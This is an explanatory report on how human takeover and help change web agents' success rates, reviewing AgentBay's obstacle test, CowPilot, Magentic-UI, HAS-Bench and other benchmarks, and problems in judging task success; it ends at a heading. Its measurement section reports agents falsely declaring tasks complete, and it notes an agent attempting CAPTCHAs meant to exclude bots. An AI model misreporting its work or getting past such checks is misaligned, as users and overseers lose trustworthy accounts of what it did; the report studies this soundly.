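# Comparing autonomous web agents with agents that can call on a person: measures, test scenarios and limits of the evidence

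## Web agents, human takeover and the three-obstacle test

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to complete a task. A user might ask one to find a return flight within a budget, enter data into a supplier's online form, or compare the mileage of two used cars. OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer web agents or tools to build them, and developers can also build them with open-source frameworks such as Browser Use and Skyvern.

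In agent-only mode, a web agent runs without any human action. In hybrid mode, a person can plan, approve, correct or take over during the run. Hybrid mode takes some of the person's time, but agents still get stuck on web pages in ways that people can easily fix, and some steps, such as paying or typing a password, should perhaps stay with a person in any case. Researchers can measure how much the person adds by running the same tasks in both modes and comparing the results.

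In December 2025, a team at Alibaba Cloud published a small comparison of an agent working alone and the same agent able to call on a person, in the paper *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025). The team tested the agent on an advertisement floating over text, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors) and a password field. *AgentBay* reports that the agent succeeded on the advertisement 27% of the time alone and 97% of the time when it could call on a person. This large gap is hard to interpret without knowing how such an agent works and what the person was there to do.

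### The loop inside a web agent

A web agent is built around a large language model. The model cannot click on anything by itself, so a surrounding program connects it to a browser. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents from their traffic and behaviour, describes the agent as working in a loop. It observes the current state of the page, reasons about the next step, selects an action, carries it out, and uses the result in its next decision.

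In each turn, according to Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a left click at a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and a short explanation of what the click is for. The program converts the grid point to a screen position, performs the click through a browser automation tool and sends the model a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model proposes no further action or the program reaches its turn limit, which is five in Google's sample code.

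The model therefore acts on the browser only through the developer's program, which can stop during each turn and bring in a person. In Google's system, the reply that contains the proposed action can also contain a safety decision to allow the action, block it, or require the user's confirmation. The loop has no comparable check that the task is complete. It normally ends when the model stops proposing actions, which can happen before the task is done.

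Agents also differ in how they read a page, and Kang and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Vision-based agents, including OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents built on Claude and Gemini, work mainly from screenshots. Browser Use works from the page's code. WebSurfer, an agent in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, relies on the accessibility tree, a compact description of the page that lists its buttons, links and text boxes with their labels. Because of these differences, an obstacle can stop one agent without affecting another. A vision-based agent may have to scroll to find a button further down, whereas an agent that reads the code may find it immediately, along with material that a human visitor would never see. An advertisement that covers a paragraph hides it in the screenshot, but the paragraph may still be in the code.

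### How a person can take part

*ReUseIt* (2025), a paper on reusable workflows for web automation, includes an overview of recent systems that let users plan with the agent, watch its actions live, take over when it gets stuck, and approve or reject critical steps. These tasks demand quite different things of the person.

The user's first chance to intervene comes before the agent opens any page. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft in which the agent first writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for a new plan, and the agent does not start until the user accepts the plan. For example, if the task is to buy a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step. The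 request was clear, but the agent lacked a fact that the user knew. Mozannar and colleagues expect early corrections to waste less time than later ones, since a run can last from a few minutes to several hours, but they present this as a hypothesis.

Once the agent is running, a person can act as a gatekeeper, approving or rejecting actions that the agent proposes without having to operate the browser. In Magentic-UI, the need for approval depends on how hard an action is to undo. Uploading a file always requires the user's consent and scrolling never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether to ask. The person does not always have to watch the agent. In the system that AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* describes, the software takes a screenshot at the point of decision and shows it to a reviewer, who chooses an option such as approve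 or reject on a web page.

A person can also step in uninvited. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each worked through 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Participants often intervened because the agent had clicked on the wrong thing or was repeating a useless action. Sometimes the agent was heading for a result the participant did not want. This was not always the agent's fault, since participants noted that they often did not mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent acting against it. Participants also took over parts of a page that the agent handled badly, including drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs, or stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they could not reverse.

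What people do after stepping in also varies. A takeover is a period in which the person controls the browser, and a handback is the return of control to the agent afterwards. Huq, Wang and colleagues measured how often the agent took at least one more action after a takeover. They combined this with the frequency, amount and timing of each participant's interventions, and sorted the participants into four groups:

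- Hands-off users hardly intervened at all.
- Collaborative users made brief corrections, relatively early, and consistently gave control back.
- Hands-on users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to keep control.

With only 20 participants, the groups are small, and the researcher chooses how many groups the clustering method produces, so the exact number is not very informative. The variation in handbacks still matters, because if a person takes over halfway and finishes the task, a success in hybrid mode is largely a human success.

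The agent can also ask the user for help. Magentic-UI treats the user as an extra member of a team of software agents, and the lead agent can assign steps to the user. Under its instructions, the lead agent should try the other agents first and turn to the user when it needs a clarification or cannot make progress. The instructions include CAPTCHAs among the things the user can help with. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the timing is difficult to get right. They had no data on when to interrupt a user, and they settled on the wording of the instructions by using the system informally.

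*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, tests unrequested takeover and requested help in separate modes. In the takeover mode, a human expert watches the agent in real time and takes control if they notice a critical error, a large deviation or a potentially irreversible action. In the assistance mode, the agent has an additional tool for requesting help and must state why it needs help and exactly what it needs. The expert performs the requested action, and the agent continues from there. Separating the modes seems sensible because a rescue depends on the expert's attention in the first and on the agent recognising that it is in trouble in the second. An agent that misreads a page with full confidence has no reason to ask for help.

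Commercial products tend to mix these forms. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the user of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can take control and hand it back, and the agent can also hand control to the user. Certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, need the user's input. The agent can also ask for feedback, but in some cases it continues if the user does not reply. A success rate for "hybrid mode" is therefore not very informative unless the researcher specifies which of these options the person had.

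### Planned and unplanned handoffs

In a planned handoff, the developer decides in advance that a person will perform a certain step, whether or not the agent could do it. Typing a password is the standard example. When a task requires a login, ChatGPT agent pauses and asks the user to take control of the browser, then resumes when the user returns control. OpenAI states that the system captures no screenshots during the takeover, which helps protect the password. Amazon's guide recommends live takeover for CAPTCHAs and for logins, including one-time security codes. It also advises developers to set time limits for these interventions and notes that a login may need a longer limit than a CAPTCHA.

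An unplanned handoff happens because the agent is stuck. Nobody knows beforehand whether or when it will happen, and either the agent or a person watching has to notice the problem.

Google's guide includes sample instructions for both planned and unplanned handoffs. The agent must stop for the user's permission before it logs in to an account or accepts terms of service. For purchases and messages, it should fill in everything needed and stop before the final click. It must never try to solve a CAPTCHA or get past any other check for robots, even one it could pass. These are all planned handoffs. In the unplanned case, an agent that cannot operate part of the page, or is caught in a loop, should ask the user to take over.

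This distinction affects what a comparison between the two modes can measure. If the design reserves a step for a person, the agent-only run fails because of a rule, and the gap between the modes doesn't measure the agent's skill. If the agent gets stuck, the gap depends on how often that happens, how reliably the agent asks for help, and how well the person deals with the problem. A CAPTCHA can be either a reserved step or a place where the agent gets stuck. Google's sample instructions make CAPTCHAs a planned handoff, while Magentic-UI lets the agent call on the user after other attempts have failed. In the AgentBay test, the agent tried to solve them.

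### The AgentBay obstacle test

AgentBay is a cloud service that provides AI agents with isolated virtual machines, which can run Windows, Linux, Android, a web browser or a code interpreter. Its main selling point is that an agent and a person can share one session. The agent works through programming interfaces, while the person watches a live stream of the screen and can take full manual control at any time. The developers ran the obstacle test as part of their own evaluation of the service, and they use it to argue that human takeover is valuable.

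Piao and colleagues tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that operated the Chrome browser. It used the ReAct method, in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The agent received no human help in agent-only mode, but in hybrid mode it could ask a person to take over when it ran into difficulties. Although AgentBay also lets a person step in unasked, Piao and colleagues describe only takeovers at the agent's request in hybrid mode, and do not mention a person editing plans or approving actions.

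| Obstacle | Success, agent-only mode | Success, hybrid mode | Average takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text under a floating ad | 27% | 97% | 5–8 seconds |
| Handling a CAPTCHA | 64% | 95% | 15–20 seconds |
| Entering a password | blank | 100% | no separate figure |

The floating ad caused the most trouble. It covered text or buttons that the agent needed, so the agent could not locate them. A person who took over could close the ad within seconds. Piao and colleagues also link these failures to some websites that react to automation tools by not loading key parts of the page. Closing an ad would not obviously solve that problem, and the results do not distinguish between the two causes.

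The agent did better on CAPTCHAs, succeeding in 64% of cases on its own. When a person took over, they completed the verification directly. The improvement in success rate of "more than 48%" given in the paper's abstract corresponds to the relative gain on this obstacle; the absolute gain is 31 percentage points.

The password result is different because the agent had no access to the user's credentials, for security reasons. In hybrid mode, a person typed the password in the sandbox and the agent then continued the task. The results table leaves the agent-only cell blank, but the text describes the same case as an absolute failure, with a failure rate of 100%. The blank is more accurate, because an agent without a password cannot show whether it would have been able to log in. Piao and colleagues themselves call the outcome an inherent result of the architecture. The 100% success rate in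 hybrid mode suggests that the handoff and the steps after it worked, but there is no agent-only result to compare it with.

The reported times are not entirely consistent. The text gives an average of 5–8 seconds for ads and 15–20 seconds for CAPTCHAs, but the summary of the test gives average intervention times of 15–30 seconds. A slow password entry could explain the upper end of that range but not the lower end, which is about twice the time given for closing an ad. It is also unclear when timing began. If the times cover only the period when the person controlled the browser, they exclude the time the person took to notice the request, open the session and work out what was wrong.

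### What the test report leaves out

The larger difficulty is missing information. Piao and colleagues do not state the number of trials, where a trial is one run of one task in one mode. The 27% could therefore stand for 3 successes in 11 trials or 270 in 1,000. They do not name the websites, and it is unclear whether the ads and CAPTCHAs were live or copies that the team set up. They name the model, the framework and the browser, but do not say whether the agent read screenshots, page code or both. That detail could change the result completely, particularly for the floating ad.

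The researchers also don't report how often the agent asked for help or give any information about the people who took over. A member of the development team who has the screen open and is waiting for a request will presumably respond faster, and perhaps more skilfully, than an ordinary user who is busy with something else. Hybrid mode still failed in 3% of cases with ads and 5% with CAPTCHAs. Possible causes, each requiring a different remedy, are that the agent didn't ask for help, the person didn't solve the problem, or the agent made an error after the person handed back control.

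The AgentBay evaluation also gives no criterion for success. In the floating-ad scenario, success could mean that the agent returned the correct text, or only that the text became visible. The difference matters because a person who has just closed the ad is already looking at the text the agent is supposed to read. The evaluation also has no human-only baseline. Having people do the same tasks without the agent would show whether it saved them any work. The paper's only other task test, a run of 14 benchmark tasks, compares a physical machine with the AgentBay sandbox, not agent-only with hybrid mode.

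In place of such a baseline, Piao and colleagues cite results from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks on which the best agent had reached 61.7% by February 2025, compared with 78% for people. They regard their own findings as consistent with these results. The WebArena figures support the general point that agents at that time performed below human level, but they do not help to interpret the 95–100% in hybrid mode, because WebArena's tasks are different and do not centre on ads, CAPTCHAs and passwords.

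The paper also gives two descriptions of its data that are difficult to reconcile. Its list of contributions describes the evaluation as "with hypothetical data", but the section on the obstacle test presents the figures as results of tests that the team conducted. No revision has resolved this. As of February 2026, the preprint's submission history contained only the original version of 4 December 2025. The percentages are therefore best treated as figures that the team reported, not as established measurements of what takeover adds.

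Even if the figures are accurate, they describe a model that is more than a year old as of December 2026, and they are a poor guide to the success rates of current agents. The test is more useful as an example of design. Many benchmarks give a single score for a long list of tasks, but this test isolates specific obstacles that require a person for different reasons. The floating ad is a problem of perception, the CAPTCHA is there to exclude automated visitors, and the password depends on what the agent is permitted to know. Because Piao and colleagues report each obstacle separately, readers can ask whether the person made up for a weakness of the agent or performed a step that the agent was never meant to take. An average would have hidden this by merging gaps of 70 and 31 points with a case that has no agent-only result.

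## What differs between the two modes

The AgentBay test compares two modes with the same model, browser and obstacle, but the agent can call on a person in only one of them. Access to a person is the experimental treatment, and it combines several things that could each raise the success rate on their own. The person may be better than the agent at reading a cluttered page, know the password, have the right to approve a payment, or keep working after the agent would have given up.

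### What a person adds

Most readers probably attribute a higher score in hybrid mode to the person's skill. The person recognises the close button on an advertisement, or notices that the agent has opened the wrong menu, and fixes the problem. A stronger model might do the same, so this part of the advantage can shrink as agents improve.

Private information is a separate matter from skill, because even a skilled agent cannot know what the user has left unsaid. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that varies how much a simulated user, played by a language model, takes part. In one example, a traveller wants to rebook a trip and at first asks only for the cheapest flight on the following day. The agent working alone keeps the original business-class cabin and fails. When it can ask, it learns that the traveller wants economy and books the right flights. If the opening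 request had specified economy, the agent might have succeeded without any human involvement during the run.

A person can also authorise actions. HAS-Bench has 35 tasks centred on actions that need a person's approval, and a run counts as safe if the agent takes none of those actions without it. Across five models, working with the simulated user raised the share of safe runs by an average of 26.9 percentage points. Part of this improvement follows from the rules of the test, because an agent on its own has nobody to ask and can pass only by leaving the protected action undone.

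Hybrid runs may also get extra time. Tests usually stop an agent after a set number of steps. A hybrid run has longer to succeed if the person's actions do not count towards that limit, or if the person restarts an agent that wrongly declared itself finished.

The person may also give the agent a second attempt. If an agent succeeds in 48% of its runs and its attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in two attempts 73% of the time (1 − 0.52²), without help. The true figure would be lower, since an agent that misreads a page once will often misread it again, and something has to recognise which attempt worked. Even so, a single agent-only attempt is a weak baseline for a hybrid run that allows several.

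People may benefit from repetition too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) adds obstacles to websites and tests both agents and people on them. It separates a person's "cold" attempt, made with only the instructions, from a "warm" attempt at the same task immediately afterwards. A person who takes over from an agent has just watched it try, so their attempt is already partly warm.

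A researcher can give the agent a rough equivalent of each addition without involving a person during the run:

| What the person adds | Agent-only equivalent |
|---|---|
| Skill | Use a stronger model |
| Private information | Put the information in the original request |
| Authority | Grant permission in advance, on a test account |
| Extra time | Raise the limit on steps or minutes |
| A second attempt | Let the agent start again after a failure |

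If the agent-only score is 50% and the hybrid score is 80%, but the agent-only score rises to 70% once the request contains the missing information, then 20 points of the original 30-point gap came from information the user could have typed at the start.

Results also depend on whether the agent receives help, not just on whether help is available. *ProSoftArena* tested an agent built on GPT-5 in a code editor. On the easier tasks, the agent succeeded 55.6% of the time alone. It scored the same with a tool for requesting help because it never used the tool. When an expert watched and could step in without being asked, success rose to 100%. On harder tasks, the agent scored 26.7% alone, 33.3% with the help tool and 73.3% with the watching expert. The percentages on the harder tasks are consistent with a set of only 15 tasks, so they are rough, but the two versions of hybrid mode were 40 points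 apart.

### From a higher score to a claim about reliability

A reader who sees AgentBay's results may conclude that human involvement makes agents reliable, because hybrid mode scored higher. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The hybrid runs succeeded more often, by the same standard of success.
2. The person's involvement caused the difference.
3. The person helped the agent to do the task, and did not simply do it instead.
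4. The improvement would hold in further runs, with other agents, people and tasks.

AgentBay's report gives too little detail about its trials and its criterion of success to establish even the first premise. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test case. It describes a Chrome extension that lets a person and an agent share a browser. The agent displays its next action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back as often as they like.

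The team used 27 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, ranging from easy to hard, and three of its members played the user. They tested two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also had people do the tasks without an agent.

| Model | Agent alone | People alone | Together | Change from agent alone | Change from people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 89% | 95% | +47 points | +6 points |
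| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 89% | 81% | +77 points | −8 points |

Gaps of 47 and 77 points are too large to be due to chance, even with 27 tasks. The measure of success is less reliable. The agent marks each task as finished or failed at the end of a run, and the user can overrule it. The users were also the developers, so they had an interest in the results they were judging.

The order of the runs is a problem for the second premise. The same three people did the tasks in both settings, and somebody who has watched an agent fail at a task knows where to step in next time. CowPilot acknowledges a possible ordering bias. Practice probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because people who can complete 89% of the tasks by themselves should be able to help an agent finish many of them without it.

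### What people achieve without the agent

That 89% matters most for the third premise, that the person helped the agent rather than replacing it. Human involvement appears to have nearly doubled GPT-4o's success rate, but GPT-4o appears to have added only 6 points to the rate people reached alone. Six points is 1.6 tasks out of 27, so a couple of slips by the people working alone could account for the difference. The CowPilot paper presents the result as a sign of possible productivity gains, but the success rates by themselves are weak evidence for that.

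Llama gained far more than GPT-4o from human involvement, so ranking the agents by improvement over agent-only mode would put Llama, the worse agent, first. Yet people completed fewer tasks with Llama than without it. An agent that nearly always fails has the most room for improvement, and a competent person can produce most of that improvement by doing the work themselves.

In CowPilot, the agents completed tasks themselves only slightly more often in hybrid runs than when working alone. The rate was 52% against 48% with GPT-4o, and 5% against 4% with Llama. Subtracting these hybrid figures from the overall hybrid success rates gives the share of runs in which a person took the last step, about 43% with GPT-4o and 76% with Llama. The last step is a crude sign of who did the work, because GPT-4o still took most of the steps overall, and a person's correction partway through may have allowed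 the agent to finish.

ProSoftArena's hybrid test had no formal human-only arm, but the team did have an expert complete each task while checking the scoring scripts. With an expert watching, GPT-5 improved from 26.7% to 73.3% on harder tasks. If experts can do all of these tasks, 73.3% is still well below what the expert could have achieved alone.

Hybrid mode could still be worthwhile, since a user may gladly accept the same success rate, or a slightly lower one, in exchange for less work. But success rates don't measure effort, so they can't show whether hybrid mode saves the user work.

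### Who supplied the answers in the Magentic-UI test

The third premise is even harder to assess when the person can give the final answer. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing, reading files and running code. One question asks what check digit a botanical database's ID number for an order of fungi would have if the number were an ISBN. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a simulated user commented on the plan, answered requests for help, and supplied an answer if the agents produced none.

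The team tried two kinds of simulated user. One ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the one the agents used. The other ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the agents, but had side information about each question, including a solution plan written by a person.

| Setting | Success rate | Approximate number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | 49 of 162 |
| With a stronger model as user | 42.6% | 69 of 162 |
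| With a user holding side information | 51.9% | 84 of 162 |

With help from the user who had side information, the agents got about 35 more questions right. In 18% of cases, or about 29 questions, that user gave the final answer because the agents had not given one. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how many of these answers were correct, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from collaboration. If all 29 were correct and the agents working alone would have failed those questions, better plans and timely help account for only about 6 of the 35. If all 29 were wrong, the entire gain came from such guidance.

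The first possibility seems more likely. The written plans often contained the correct answer, and the simulated user had no tools for looking anything up. When it answered in the agents' place, it presumably relied on the plan, on what the agents had already found, or on the model's own knowledge. The user also gave the solution away to the agents in 6% of the tasks where they gave the final answer, even though the researchers had tuned its instructions to prevent this. The whole 21.6-point gain therefore can't be attributed to collaboration.

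The agents asked the stronger user for help in only 4.3% of tasks, about 7 questions, yet they answered about 20 more questions correctly. Most of the gain must have come from comments on the plan, answers supplied at the end, or variation between runs. It is also unclear whether the agents needed a user at all. When Mozannar and colleagues ran the entire system on o4-mini without a user, it scored 42.52% on GAIA's separate test set, close to the 42.6% with the stronger user. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that giving the agents the better model could achieve about as much as giving them a user with that model.

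Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. Their point about timing is fair, but the results may overstate the value of the information users can provide, since few real users have a written solution to the task they are delegating.

### When involving a user lowers success

The fourth premise, that the improvement carries over to other settings, has a clear counterexample. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents on 114 telephone problems. The agent can change settings in the customer's account, but only the customer, played by GPT-4.1, can operate the phone. To fix a data connection, the agent may have to ask the customer to check the status bar and then switch off airplane mode.

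In a comparison version without a user, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the problems with a user, and o4-mini solved 42%. Without one, their success rates were 18 and 25 points higher, which puts them at about 52% and 67%.

This comparison is not simply the reverse of the AgentBay test, because removing the user also gave the agent a clear description of the problem and direct control of the phone, so it gained information and authority. The simulated user also made errors, although annotators found ones serious enough to prevent success in only 3 of 50 conversations. The lesson for web agents is that information and authority help less when the agent has to get them through conversation. An agent that hands a login page to a person must explain what it needs and, when it regains control, understand what has changed.

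Barres and colleagues also separated reasoning from communication. In a third version, the agent received the correct sequence of actions in advance but still had to guide the user through it. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, and o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1, so the user was not the only difficulty. On problems that needed more than seven actions, the agents failed almost every time when they had to work through the user, and working without a user gave them less of an advantage than on shorter problems.

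Agents also tended to do better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable with a phone than with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. CowPilot was tested with three developers as users, so its results may not hold for either kind of user.

HAS-Bench covers five models and 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Its standard hybrid setting, in which the agent and a simulated user work as equal partners, raised the rate of full success by an average of 8.4 percentage points over the agent alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points overall. Its rate rose from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks but fell from 16.1% to 9.7% on airline tasks, or from 5 to 3 tasks out of 31.

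Averages of this kind conceal losses. If *a* is the success rate of the agent alone, *r* the share of its failures that succeed in hybrid mode, and *b* the share of its successes that fail in hybrid mode, then:

gain = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *b*

GPT-4.1 solved 45 of the 115 coding tasks alone and 60 with the simulated user. Wu and colleagues report that the user's participation rescued 34.3% of the failures, or 24 of 70. Since the net gain was only 15, the agent must have failed nine tasks in hybrid mode that it had solved alone. Each task ran once per setting, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the rescues and reversals. But a person can also interrupt an agent that was on the right track, or give it a correction that it misapplies.

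In a further test on coding and research, the simulated user volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. Average success rose again, but 13 tasks that had succeeded under equal partnership now failed, while 27 that had failed now succeeded.

Llama 3.1 8B gained 77 points in CowPilot, but in HAS-Bench its rate of full success fell by 0.2 points on average. The tasks differ, and so does the user's role. CowPilot's users could operate the browser and finish the job themselves. In HAS-Bench the simulated user mostly answers questions, comments and authorises actions, which is of little use if the agent cannot carry out the work. The contrast supports the suspicion that Llama's success in CowPilot was largely due to its users.

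The premise also requires the improvement to hold from one run to the next. Barres and colleagues ran every task four times and calculated how often an agent would succeed in every one of several attempts. The scores fell as the number of attempts grew. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on average and tasks are independent, somebody who delegates five tasks a day will see all five succeed on only 77% of days.

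### Evidence from 106 experiments

Research on people working with AI is older than web agents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, so they could compare the combination with three baselines.

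Each result is expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Baseline for the human-AI combination | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
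| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The best-known result is negative, but it uses a demanding baseline, the stronger partner working alone. On average, the combination did worse than that baseline, which does not mean that adding a person made the AI worse. Comparing hybrid with agent-only mode corresponds to the row for AI alone, where the average effect was positive but uncertain.

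That average combines two different situations. Where the human was better than the AI, adding the human raised performance over the AI alone by 2.20, a very large effect. Where the AI was better, adding the human lowered performance by 0.53. One experiment in the collection used the same setup and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

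So far, people have mostly outperformed web agents. In CowPilot, they beat GPT-4o by 41 points. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, published in September 2026, tested people and agents on obstructed websites. People succeeded 75.0% of the time on their warm attempt, made just after they had done the same task, against 44.5% for the strongest agent tested, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The practice favours the people somewhat, but the gap is wide enough to expect a benefit from letting them take over. If agents overtake people on a task, the same evidence predicts that routine human intervention will start to do harm.

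The prediction is tentative because the experiments look little like web automation. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave input and a human made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one of them, an AI classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed on the rest, much as a web agent might ask for help. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But across the three experiments, the average advantage over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work in advance may help or hurt.

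Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that one partner cannot do alone, which would exclude AgentBay's password test. The floating-ad test fits their framework better because an agent and a person can each attempt it, but AgentBay has no human-only baseline.

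## Measuring task success

A success rate depends on a person or program deciding which runs succeeded, which is often difficult. Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a hotel room for 14 May. An advertisement blocks the cancellation terms, so the agent calls on a person, who closes it. The agent then reads the terms correctly, books the room for 15 May and reports that the booking is complete. The handoff worked and nearly every step was correct, but the user has no room for 14 May.

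Task success means that the run produced the requested end state, as confirmed by a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own report. By that definition, the hotel run failed. Mistakes of this kind are common. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best of them, OpenAI's Operator, often overlooked numbers and dates in the instructions or applied the wrong range. Errors in filtering and sorting made up 57.7% of its failures.

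### The end state and its substitutes

For each task, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* lists the changes the agent must make and the data it must leave alone. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message. The agent gets no credit if the page displays "Saved" but nothing was saved, because the check reads the website's stored data. The equivalent for the hotel task would be one booking for 14 May and no other booking or charge.

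The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false completion, in which an agent reports success on a task it has not completed. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false completions made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* tested agents on obstructed websites, and between 54% and 85% of the runs that its six main agents declared finished had failed. Some of those sites returned fake success messages, so the rate on ordinary websites is probably lower.

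Relying on the agent's report would also distort a comparison between the two modes. In hybrid mode, a watching person may notice that the booking is wrong and tell the agent to fix it. In agent-only mode, a task with the same mistake would count as a success, so the comparison would understate how much the person helped.

Getting past an obstacle is only one step towards the end state. In the AgentBay test, the agent got past an ad in 27% of runs alone and 97% with a person. If it then completed the rest of the task 60% of the time in both modes, task success would be about 16% alone and 58% with a person, and the gap would fall from 70 percentage points to 42. An obstacle test can still report how often the agent got past the obstacle, but not as task success.

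Measuring partial progress helps show where runs go wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) scores process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall before it can add it to the cart gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. On one benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of runs by process but only 39.9% by outcome. The process score has a drawback for comparisons with hybrid mode, because it excuses CAPTCHAs and login walls as outside the agent's control, even though a person could have prevented these failures.

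Even a plain success rate can mean different things in different papers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) counts a run as successful if the agent reaches the right item with enough information to act, even if it never makes the final commitment, so an agent that stops to ask permission before paying can still succeed. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) counts every CAPTCHA that the agent hands to a person as a failure. That makes sense as a measure of autonomy, but it means that handing over a CAPTCHA could never raise the score of hybrid mode.

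### Programs and people as judges

The most direct check is a program that reads the website's stored data after the run. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such programs with a language-model judge on 120 completed runs. The programs agreed with human verdicts on 113 runs, and the model agreed on 95. A run that narrowly fails can look right on the screen, but the stored data show whether the change took place.

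Scoring programs mostly err by being too strict. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of the scoring scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The auditors found no false passes, but one annotator identified 37 successful runs that the scripts had rejected, and another identified 35. In one such run, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of permitted names. This strictness can lower a score considerably. In WebArena data cited by Xue and colleagues, people judged that an agent built on Claude 3.7 had succeeded in 55.1% of runs, while the benchmark's rules passed only 30.8%.

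Some checks are also too lenient. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. A test battery should therefore include a do-nothing run, which takes almost no effort and identifies any task that an idle agent can pass.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of check on 300 tasks in 20 web applications. Each task has a short list of criteria, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. Where the correct result is unambiguous, a program alone checks it. Otherwise, a program first checks the stored data or the final answer, a second program looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and a model makes the last check. A later check can pass a run that an earlier one rejected, but it cannot reverse a pass. This makes the method less likely to reject unexpected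 but correct solutions, but it also produces some extra false passes. By this standard, the best agents succeeded on 62.3% of tasks in November 2026.

Researchers can rarely read the database of a live airline or shop. They can sometimes check the order page of a test account, but otherwise they need people or models to judge whether the agent succeeded from screenshots and a log of its actions. Human judges do not always agree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students who watched recordings of agents using phone apps gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time.

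Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most runs have the same outcome. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a model judge agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 answers, or 96%. But people had marked 43 of the 50 as wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have reached 86%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

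The judge and the people would agree on 76% of answers by chance, given how often each marked an answer correct. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.83. The judge that rejects everything would have a kappa of 0. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

Agreement between raters also depends on the question they are asked. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) had users submit a task, watch two agents attempt it and vote for the better one or a tie. New raters then judged a sample of 25 of these contests. Their majority matched the original vote in 63.2% of comparisons, and two model judges, GPT-4o and o4-mini, matched it in 68% and 58%. The raters were choosing between agents that could both have failed, so these figures don't measure how often people disagree about whether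 a task succeeded. Most of the disagreement concerned ties, and when the researchers removed tie votes, the new majority matched the original vote every time.

### Model judges on live websites

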